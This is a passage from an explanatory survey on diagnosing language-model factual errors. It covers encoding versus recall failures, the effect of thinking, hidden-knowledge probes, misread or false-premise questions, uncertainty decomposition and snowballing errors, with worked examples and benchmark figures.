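From the 1B to the 27B Gemma model, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling adds to what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access to it. However, a larger model also has more stored facts that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell with each step up in size across the four Gemma models, from 91% to 67%, 51% and 41%, so the larger models were better at recall too.

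### Rare facts

Researchers have long known that models make more errors on rarely mentioned facts, and have usually blamed limited storage. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of rarity. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The gap between rare and popular facts was 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall. The recall gap was also clearly larger than the encoding gap in nine other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models.

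Encoding rates near 100% can differ by only a few percentage points, so the comparison looks different when made in terms of failures. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely not to be recalled once encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity therefore affects storage as well as recall. But about 35% of all rare facts were encoded and not recalled, while only 5.5% were not encoded, so Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare Wikipedia facts are probably mostly recall failures.

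### Reversed questions and recognition

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer encoded facts when the question reversed the order used in the article. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. One explanation for this drop, known as the reversal curse, is that the model learns the link in only one direction, for example from a band to its bassist.

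Calderon and colleagues argue against this explanation, concluding from the multiple-choice tasks that models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. If the reverse link were absent, reverse questions should be harder than direct ones in every format. In multiple choice, they were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

A one-way link could give the same result, though. The multiple-choice version of the reverse question lists Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Given these names, a model can recall each band's bassist, which is the direction it learned. It can also rule out Friends Again, since the other founders had left that band, according to the question. The multiple-choice results still show that the model has stored something about the fact, so a wrong answer to the reverse question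 doesn't mean that the fact is missing.

Models can also recognise an answer before they can produce it in either direction. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on paraphrased statements of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, which the models couldn't have learned earlier. The models learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could give the right one. With too little training, recognition could be well above chance while recall was near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly.

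*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after further training on specialist questions. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This evidence is weaker because those benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA.

These results complicate the advice to fix recall failures by changing post-training. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, the gap between recognition and recall usually closed as the models saw the fact more often. Some recall failures may therefore happen because a model has learned the fact only weakly, and more training text about it could help.

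### How the pass rules inflate recall failure

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently. It would then encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. About a third of all facts would look encoded but not recalled, even though the passage made no difference to the model's chances. GPT-5's actual figures, 95% encoded and 62% known without thinking, are close to these.

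In practice the passes aren't independent, since a model that fails one wording will often fail the other. Requiring the reverse questions as well still roughly doubles the failure rate. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of its encoded facts, and at least one of all four questions for about 35%. For a single direct question, the rate would be between about 9% and 17%, depending on how often the model fails both wordings.

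Recall failure is therefore real, but the main figures overstate how often a user would see it. They suit a strict idea of knowledge, in which a model should be able to answer in any form. Someone sorting wrong answers should look at the grade for the question the user asked. The fairest comparison is between the direct question in the article's wording and the same question asked after the passage, because they differ mainly in whether the model is given the passage.

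Calderon and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other thresholds, up to 0.99. That check doesn't address this problem, because they kept the rules requiring one pass out of two and four passes out of four.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passage about Love and Money gives the band's style, its city, the year it formed and the names of the other three members. A model that never learned who played bass could use these details to narrow the choice. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting facts that were easy to guess from the passage. They seem to have mostly succeeded, since Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts despite having the same passages. But a stronger model has more information about Scottish bands and may guess better. A tester could measure this guessing by building the same tasks from articles about events after the model's training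 data ends.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller hint by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from just starting the reply for the model.

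Giving a model the first token of the correct answer as a hint narrows the possible answers, since "Bob" rules out most bassists. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued more confidently from the correct token, which suggests that they recognised it, though they rarely found it without help. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

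A model can recall a fact and still not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model must choose between two scientists and is also asked, in separate questions, for the fact that rules one out and the fact that fits the other. In about 61% of its wrong choices, a configuration labelled Claude-low answered both separate questions correctly. WikiProfile can't detect such errors, because each of its questions concerns a single fact.

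### How thinking helps recall

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and less than 20% of those that weren't encoded. It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

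Calderon and colleagues take the difference between encoded and unencoded facts as a sign that thinking helps the model find what it has stored. But part of the difference may come from the pass rules. In the invented example, one more correct response to the last question would have been enough for the fact to count as known. The model would probably have to improve on all four questions for a fact it never stored.

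The consistency of the answers is better evidence. If thinking only made the responses more varied, the model would more often give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but it wouldn't be right more consistently. In most of the models trained to think, both improved. The 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma models, which the researchers had only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently.

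Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge stayed the same. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from EntityQuestions, which asks for simple facts such as a book's author or a singer's record label. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that thinking increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. They found no sign that thinking helped more with complex questions than with simple ones, although the test included few complex ones.

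They then looked for two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is the extra computation a model gets from each token it generates before its answer, whatever the token's content. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

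In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

The second mechanism is priming, in which related facts make the right answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that gave the answer. They then switched thinking off and added the remaining facts to the prompt. This recovered most of the improvement that thinking had brought over many attempts, and worked much better than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly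 named Birendra. Given filler instead, it named the seventh king.

The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear in the list in another role, and the model might have picked it from there. The listed facts can also be false and lead to a wrong answer, which is then a snowballed error.

Which of the two mechanisms matters more depends on the measure. On a single answer, filler in thinking mode achieved about three-quarters or more of the accuracy gain from ordinary thinking, which scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets of questions. Over many attempts, filler fell short of real thinking, and the content of the thinking mattered more. Priming may also explain why the Wikipedia passage works, since it supplies related facts that the model would otherwise have to recall itself.

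### Answers a model almost never gives

Even a thousand attempts may not bring out a stored fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model's hidden states reveal but its answers don't. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one:

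K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs).

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or of calling it "True" when asked. The other score came from a linear probe trained on different questions to predict from hidden states whether an answer was correct. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when this internal score gives a higher K than any score based on output. The probe's K was higher for every model and type of question. It exceeded the best output-based K by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

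One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced "Volvo Buses", the name in the answer key. The researchers paired each of the two correct names with each of four wrong ones. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct name higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, so the model may have misread the question rather than failed to recall the maker.

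For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. Luck is unlikely to explain so many cases, since with 50 different wrong answers, random scores would put the correct one first only about 2% of the time. Such cases still made up 7.2% of questions under a stricter criterion, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

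Repeated sampling therefore can't prove that a fact is missing. Training has a similar limit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers common, but only if the model already produces them occasionally. A high rank from the probe is weaker evidence of storage than a correct answer, because the probe only ranks the candidates it is given. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge may be ordinary recall failure that the right context would resolve. Running the Wikipedia passages and the probe on the same facts would test this.

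### Does rewording matter?

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions in the article's wording with questions in everyday language, and none showed a significant difference. But Kim and colleagues could correct most errors by asking again in other ways.

Both results can hold, because the first concerns average accuracy and the second concerns individual answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right under each of two wordings. The second wording could still correct 60 of the 300 errors made under the first wording, if 60 answers that were right became wrong.

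The two methods also set different standards for success, so the same fact can count as recovered under one but not the other. For the errors that Kim and colleagues could correct, about 15% of attempts typically succeeded. At that rate, eight attempts have about a 73% chance of including at least one right answer, but only a 0.3% chance of being mostly right. Kim and colleagues also tried many more wordings, and tested only fairly small models.

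A tester investigating a particular wrong answer should therefore still try other wordings, but shouldn't expect any one style of question to work better in general.

The table below applies the two schemes, and the six-answer test from Simhi and colleagues, to the same behaviour. In the table, the tester begins with a direct question, and thinking is off unless noted. The label "recall failure" changes to "recall with thinking" if the model passes all four questions with thinking on.

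| What the model does | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues | Where the labels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly in every wording and both directions | Known | No error | Direct recall | They agree |
| Always answers the direct question but fails the reverse one | Known | No error | Recall failure | Only the last scheme tests the reverse question |
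| Fails the first wording but succeeds with one paraphrase in ten | Missing, or left out | Semantic illusion | Recall failure if it passes an encoding task, otherwise encoding failure | One success is enough only for the second scheme |
| Fails every paraphrase but completes the passage | Missing | Confabulation or expressed uncertainty | Recall failure | Only the last scheme allows the passage as help |
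| Fails every paraphrase and both encoding tasks, but passes all four questions with thinking | Missing | Confabulation or expressed uncertainty | Inference without encoding | Only the last scheme tests thinking separately |
| Gives wrong answers in every test | Missing | Confabulation | Encoding failure | They agree that the fact appears to be missing |
| Always declines to answer | Missing | Expressed uncertainty | Left out | Only the first scheme treats declining as a sign of a missing fact |

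## Recognising a misread question

A model can seem not to know a fact when it actually misreads the question. This can happen if every paraphrase keeps the name "Boardwalk" and the model takes it to mean the Sheffield club each time. A tester who gets no correct answer, or gets one only with some wordings, therefore needs to check which question the model answered.

### Four forms of misreading

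The simplest kind of misreading involves an ambiguous name or phrase. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If the answer key lists only Holloway, a model that answers Johansson gets no credit for a true answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists six things a question can leave open: the time, the place, the version of a work, which of several namesakes is meant, the sense of a phrase, and the scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle.

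Ordinary questions are often ambiguous. AmbigQA, a benchmark that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020, lists the possible readings of questions from Natural Questions, and more than half of those questions have several plausible answers. In the earlier six-answer test, Llama appeared to lack far more of the facts in Natural Questions than in TriviaQA. Part of that gap may come from questions where Llama's answers fit a different reading from the answer key's.

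A model can also accept a false premise. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a question that asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid", when the church is in Barcelona. A model that replies "Antoni Gaudí" names the right architect but doesn't correct the location.

Sometimes a model drops a condition from the question. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) asked GPT-4o for three explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world. GPT-4o included Ferdinand Magellan even though it had the relevant fact, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag.

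A model may answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday". The dates now work without a trick, since Monday is three days after Friday, but a model may still answer that Friday is the horse.

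### The Moses illusion in people and models

Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported this last form in people in 1981, calling it the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", even though it was Noah who took them. The instructions told people to say "wrong" if they noticed an error in a question, so they weren't answering "two" just to be polite. They seem to get past the false premise by answering the familiar question about Noah.

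The illusion depends on how well the wrong word fits. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) illustrates this with a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy, a dog, appears. People often overlook the error if he is described as a cat, but are more likely to notice if he is described as a mouse. One explanation is that readers check words only for a partial match with what they remember. Moses may match well enough because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure.

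Early language models made similar errors. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a 2022 version of GPT-3 missed the false premise 72% of the time when asked questions like the one about the Sagrada Família.

Fascendini and colleagues gave 30 riddles and 30 easier, altered versions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each and with thinking switched off. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions, whereas 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the altered riddles correctly, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of its attempts.

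Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models continued it almost word for word in up to 43% of cases. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. The comparison with people is less informative because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The Moses illusion depends on a familiar story, which the remaining participants didn't have.

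Thinking doesn't reliably prevent misreadings. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without thinking correctly answered that the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model decided the pair must be only temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci numbers.

A model that answers the familiar version of an altered question may have taken the change for a typing error and tried to answer what the user meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often lost more than 60% of their score on subtly altered school problems. To test for this explanation, the researchers repeated the problems, telling the models that they contained no mistakes and should be followed literally. If the added text removes an error, the model may have noticed the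 change and overridden it, although the instruction may also have made it read more carefully.

Failure rates on altered puzzles depend on how researchers chose the puzzles. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers instructed puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer, so failures on that set show that the error exists but don't measure how often it occurs. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variations of 25 logic puzzles and found that eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations.

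### Asking the model to restate the question

The easiest way to test for a misreading is to start a new conversation and ask the model to restate the question without answering it, spelling out which people, places and dates it refers to. If the model writes "the Boardwalk in Sheffield", a misreading is likely. The conversation needs to be new because a model that has already answered "The Clash" may restate the question to fit that answer.

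A correct restatement is weaker evidence, because a model may examine a question more carefully when restating it than when answering it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when asked the questions themselves, models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

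Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous can also produce false alarms. Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and some called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model's ability to list two readings on request doesn't mean it was uncertain between them when it answered.

Asking the model to restate the question is least useful when its answer ignores one of the question's conditions. Hao and colleagues found that models often acknowledged that an answer did not fully meet the request and then gave it anyway, especially when the answer was someone famous. Such a model would probably restate the question correctly, so the restatement would not reveal the error.

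### Asking a version with only one reading

The tester next rewrites the question so that it can mean only one thing. Tang and colleagues require the new version to have exactly one correct answer, which must also be acceptable for the original question. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" meets both requirements. A question about who voiced Mowgli in the same film meets only the first, because its answer doesn't fit the original question about the snake.

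For the other forms of misreading, the tester corrects the false premise, repeats the dropped condition in its own sentence, or changes the setting so that the question no longer resembles a famous one. For example, the altered riddle could become a question about a sales representative who arrives in Leeds on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday.

If the model answers the clear version of a question correctly and the original wrongly, it probably misread the original. If it still says "The Clash" after the tester has named Manchester, clarifying the question wasn't enough to fix the error. The model may lack the fact, fail to recall it, or have stored a false one.

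Naming Manchester can also hint at the answer, since Oasis are a famous Manchester band. The tester can avoid this by ruling out the wrong reading instead, as in "the Boardwalk club, not the one in Sheffield". If the model then answers Oasis, the name of their home city can't have prompted it.

A clear version of the question may also fail because the intended reading is missing from the model's knowledge. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can reach. A model that has never learned about the 1967 film can only answer for the 2016 one. This misreading comes from missing knowledge, so a clearer question won't help unless it also supplies the missing fact.

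### Finding a question that the wrong answer fits

A wrong answer is sometimes the right answer to a similar question. For example, "The Clash" is correct for the Sheffield club, and "Friday is the horse" is correct for the original riddle. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. If a question has several conditions, the tester can remove them one at a time and check whether the answer becomes correct.

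Hao and colleagues call it intent hallucination when a model leaves out part of a request or responds to something that isn't in it. Their benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 requests, and they tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on samples of 150. When asked for lists of people or things that met several conditions, the models met every condition in 20% (Mistral 7B) to 57% (Llama 3 70B) of cases. Other requests referred to a text that the researchers had removed, and no model gave a flawless reply to more than 29% of these.

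The researchers conclude that adding conditions consistently makes errors more likely, though the share of flawless lists fell in only 16 of 21 comparisons between easier and harder requests. The scores also can't show why a model broke a condition. Asked for explorers born outside England and Portugal, a model might include Magellan because it ignored the condition or because it didn't know where he was born. Asking the model separately for his birthplace would distinguish these two causes.

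Nearly every wrong answer is the right answer to some other question, so finding such a question afterwards can be a coincidence. The tester should decide in advance which questions count as nearby, for example those about other places with the same name, those with one condition removed, and the famous version of a riddle. It also helps to check whether other plausible wrong answers fit these questions. If the Stone Roses and Joy Division would each fit one too, the match with The Clash is only weak evidence of a misreading.

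### Asking about the premise separately

A tester who suspects that a model has accepted a false premise can ask about the premise alone, for example "In which city is the Sagrada Família?" If the model answers "Barcelona" after accepting an earlier question that placed the church in Madrid, it had stored the fact but didn't use it. If it answers "Madrid", it may have stored the wrong city or be guessing.

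To test whether a model knows a fact, an open question works better than asking whether a statement is true, because models can be biased towards one reply. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave models individual premises to judge. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false premises in a set built from Wikidata, but also 26% of the true ones. On premises about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones and 67% of the true ones. So when it rejects a false premise about cancer, that is weak evidence that it knows the truth. If an open question isn't possible, the tester should ask about both the false statement and a matching true one, and count the fact as known only if the model gets both right.

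Over-rejection matters even more when someone uses premise checks to search a large set of questions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found false premises in about 13%, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 7% to 21%. Suppose each question has one premise and Gemini performs as it did on the Wikidata set. It would correctly reject 0.13 × 0.92 ≈ 12% of all premises and wrongly reject 0.87 × 0.26 ≈ 23%, so only about a third of the rejected premises would be false.

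In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Wagner found a bias in the other direction. He asked five smaller models whether whole questions rested on sound premises, and they mostly said yes. He used 1,000 questions from CREPE, a benchmark of real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with false premises. He used AUROC to measure how well the models' replies separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a random false-premise question looks more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored from 0.43 to 0.67, lower than probes trained on their hidden states. Telling a model to check premises while answering led it to challenge sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%.

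Models are also less likely to dispute a false premise when the user states it firmly. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to dispute 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the strongest level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

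These failures include neutral replies, and a model that writes the article may just be following the instruction. Comparing the five strengths still helps with diagnosis, because the claim is the same in each. If a model disputes a claim when asked neutrally but supports it when the user sounds certain, missing knowledge isn't the cause.

### How uncertainty divides

When a model gives varying answers to one question, the variation may come from how it reads the question or from what it knows. Entropy measures the variation. If the model gives each answer a with probability P(a), the entropy in bits is

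H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a).

It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it gives two answers equally often. With R standing for the reading, the total divides into two parts:

H(A) = I(A; R) + H(A | R).

H(A | R) is the answer's entropy once the reading is fixed, averaged over the readings. I(A; R), the mutual information between reading and answer, is the entropy that fixing the reading removes. Researchers often describe the uncertainty due to an ambiguous question as aleatoric and the uncertainty due to missing knowledge as epistemic.

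Suppose a model takes the Boardwalk to be in Manchester half the time and in Sheffield the other half, and always answers "Oasis" for Manchester and "The Clash" for Sheffield. Each answer has a probability of ½, so the entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. All of it comes from the reading, because the answer never varies once the city is fixed. Naming the city in the question would therefore remove the entropy.

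Another model has no information about either club, so it picks one of the two names at random under either reading of the question. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but fixing the reading by naming the city wouldn't reduce it.

A third model always takes the club to be in Sheffield and always answers "The Clash". Its answers have zero entropy, just like those of a model that knows the right answer and always gives it.

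| What the model does | Total | Due to the reading | Left once the reading is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies its reading but knows both facts | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Guesses under either reading | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always misreads the question the same way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confident misreadings like the third model's also occur in practice. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores were lower when models answered ambiguous questions than when they gave wrong answers, because a model can stick to one reading. Models can miss false premises in the same way. On CREPE, Wagner found that the models' confidence in their answers separated false-premise questions from sound ones with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58, close to guessing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined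 with information about whether the question is ambiguous.

### Estimating the two parts

To use the formula, a tester needs a list of possible readings of the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gets this list by having a language model write several clarified versions of the question. The model under test answers each version ten times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. Disagreement between the answers to different versions estimates the part of the uncertainty due to the reading, and the average disagreement among answers to the same version estimates the rest.

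This method can detect the third model's misreading, but only if the list includes Manchester. The model would then answer "Oasis" for the Manchester version and "The Clash" for the Sheffield one, giving 1 bit across the two, even though its answers to the original question never vary.

The quality of the list of clarified versions mattered a great deal. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 AmbigQA questions, the method separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of answers to the original question. With clarified versions written by the benchmark's human annotators, it reached 0.898. That figure may overstate the method's performance, because the annotators wrote several versions only for questions they considered ambiguous.

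In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring ambiguity by how much the clarified versions of a question differ in meaning, without using the answers. Comparing answers can hide ambiguity when a model makes the same guess under every reading, and exaggerate it when the model answers two equivalent versions differently. Across three benchmarks, the new method raised the average AUROC from 0.609 to 0.633 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On AmbigQA, the benchmark closest to closed-book questions, the two methods performed about equally well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older method scored 0.720 and the new one 0.715.

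The method that needs less compute seems better for finding ambiguous questions, but someone sorting wrong answers by cause still needs the model's answers. If a model answers "The Clash" for both clubs, the question is ambiguous, but the ambiguity didn't cause the error, because specifying the club doesn't change the answer.

Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, has the model list every answer it considers plausible, write a clarified question for each, and then answer those questions afresh. An answer stays on the list only if the model gives it again often enough. With GPT-5.5, the method succeeded on only 19.9% of 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, where success meant finding exactly the set of answers the model could reach. Errors in the benchmark's annotations account for some of the failures. A model can also repeat the same false answer every time, so an answer that stays on the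 list may still be false.

Some of the entropy left after fixing the reading can come from a question having several right answers. Asked to name a member of Oasis, a model might say "Liam Gallagher" half the time and "Noel Gallagher" the other half. That gives 1 bit of entropy without any misreading or gap in knowledge. *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty scores became worse at spotting errors on questions with several right answers, and that this drop was larger than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes dividing uncertainty into three parts, one of which is the randomness of sampling. In all these schemes, a tester has to check whether the varying answers are wrong before treating the variation as a lack of knowledge.

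### Holding the reading fixed

Kim and colleagues use the label "semantic illusion" for any error that asking again can correct, so it covers both misread questions and facts the model failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues' scheme can also count a misread question as a recall failure. For example, a model might complete a Wikipedia passage correctly because the passage shows which band or place it is about, but misread the plain question.

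To separate the two causes, the tester can vary the wording while keeping the reading the same:

1. Write a clear version of the question, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, not the one in Sheffield?"
2. Write about ten paraphrases of it that all identify the club in the same way.
3. Ask the model to restate each one, and drop any that it still takes to be about Sheffield.
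4. Put the remaining paraphrases to the model, along with the same number of paraphrases of the original question.

Suppose the model answers three of ten paraphrases correctly when the club is ambiguous and nine of ten when it is clear. If the paraphrases were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so misreading probably caused most of the errors. If the scores are three and four instead, making the club clear helps little. The model can produce the fact under some wordings but not others, which points to a recall problem.

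A paraphrase needs to test the same fact as the original question, as well as have the same answer. "Which band did Noel Gallagher join in 1991?" has only one correct answer, which is also right for the Boardwalk question, so it meets both of Tang and colleagues' requirements, but it tests a different fact. They acknowledge that a valid clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning, but say this doesn't happen in practice because they write each one from the original question. A tester writing paraphrases by hand should check that each one still asks who played their first gig at the club.

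The added words might also help just by making the question more specific. To check this, the tester can add a detail that fits both clubs, such as "a nightclub in northern England". If that corrects as many answers as ruling out Sheffield does, the model probably didn't need help choosing the club.

The tester can then keep the wording and change only the city. The table applies if the model answered "The Clash" to the original question.

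| Answer for Manchester | Answer for Sheffield | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | The Clash | The model misread the original question |
| The Clash | The Clash | The reading isn't the main problem |
| Oasis | Oasis | The model favours Oasis once the question names a city, and may be guessing |
| Varies with the wording | The Clash | The model has trouble recalling the Manchester fact, and may also have misread the question |

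If the model still answers incorrectly after the question has been clarified, the tester should repeat the tests for missing knowledge and failed recall using the clarified question. Otherwise the original ambiguity would affect those results too.

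## Finding the first error in a chain

The tests so far treat a wrong answer as a single claim. A longer reply may contain a dozen false sentences because the model made one mistake and then wrote the rest to match it. A tester who sorted each false sentence separately might conclude that the model lacks a dozen facts. To find out which errors depend on the first one, the tester corrects it and lets the model continue from there.

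### The study that named snowballing

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- **Primes:** Is a given number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** Did a US senator ever represent a given state and attend a given college? The right answer was always no.
- **Flights:** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The right answer was always no.

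A model defending a wrong answer has to supply a false detail that is easy to check, such as a factor, a senator or a flight. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no, claiming that it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably solve large problems about primes or flights in the computation it does for a single token, so its first word is partly a guess. That word stays in the text, and a coherent continuation has to agree with it.

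| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: primes | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Wrong answers: senators | 30.6% | 87.0% |
| Wrong answers: flights | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Own false claims rejected: primes | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Own false claims rejected: senators | 64.1% | 74.3% |
| Own false claims rejected: flights | 96.6% | 94.3% |

On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its counts, 98 of 153, make 64.1%, which would lower ChatGPT's average to 66%.) ChatGPT did much worse on factors, failing to reject almost two-thirds of its false ones, so those errors may have come from poor arithmetic rather than from supporting an answer it had already given.

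The check on factors also favours a model that tends to answer "No", because that was always the right answer when the factor was false. The senator questions give better evidence, because the model sometimes gave the correct answer itself. GPT-4 had claimed that John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, but it named Bowdoin College when asked separately.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing still occurred in 123 of ChatGPT's 141 remaining errors and 55 of GPT-4's 58, but it now started from a false step in the working instead of an early "Yes" or "No". Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 had little effect.

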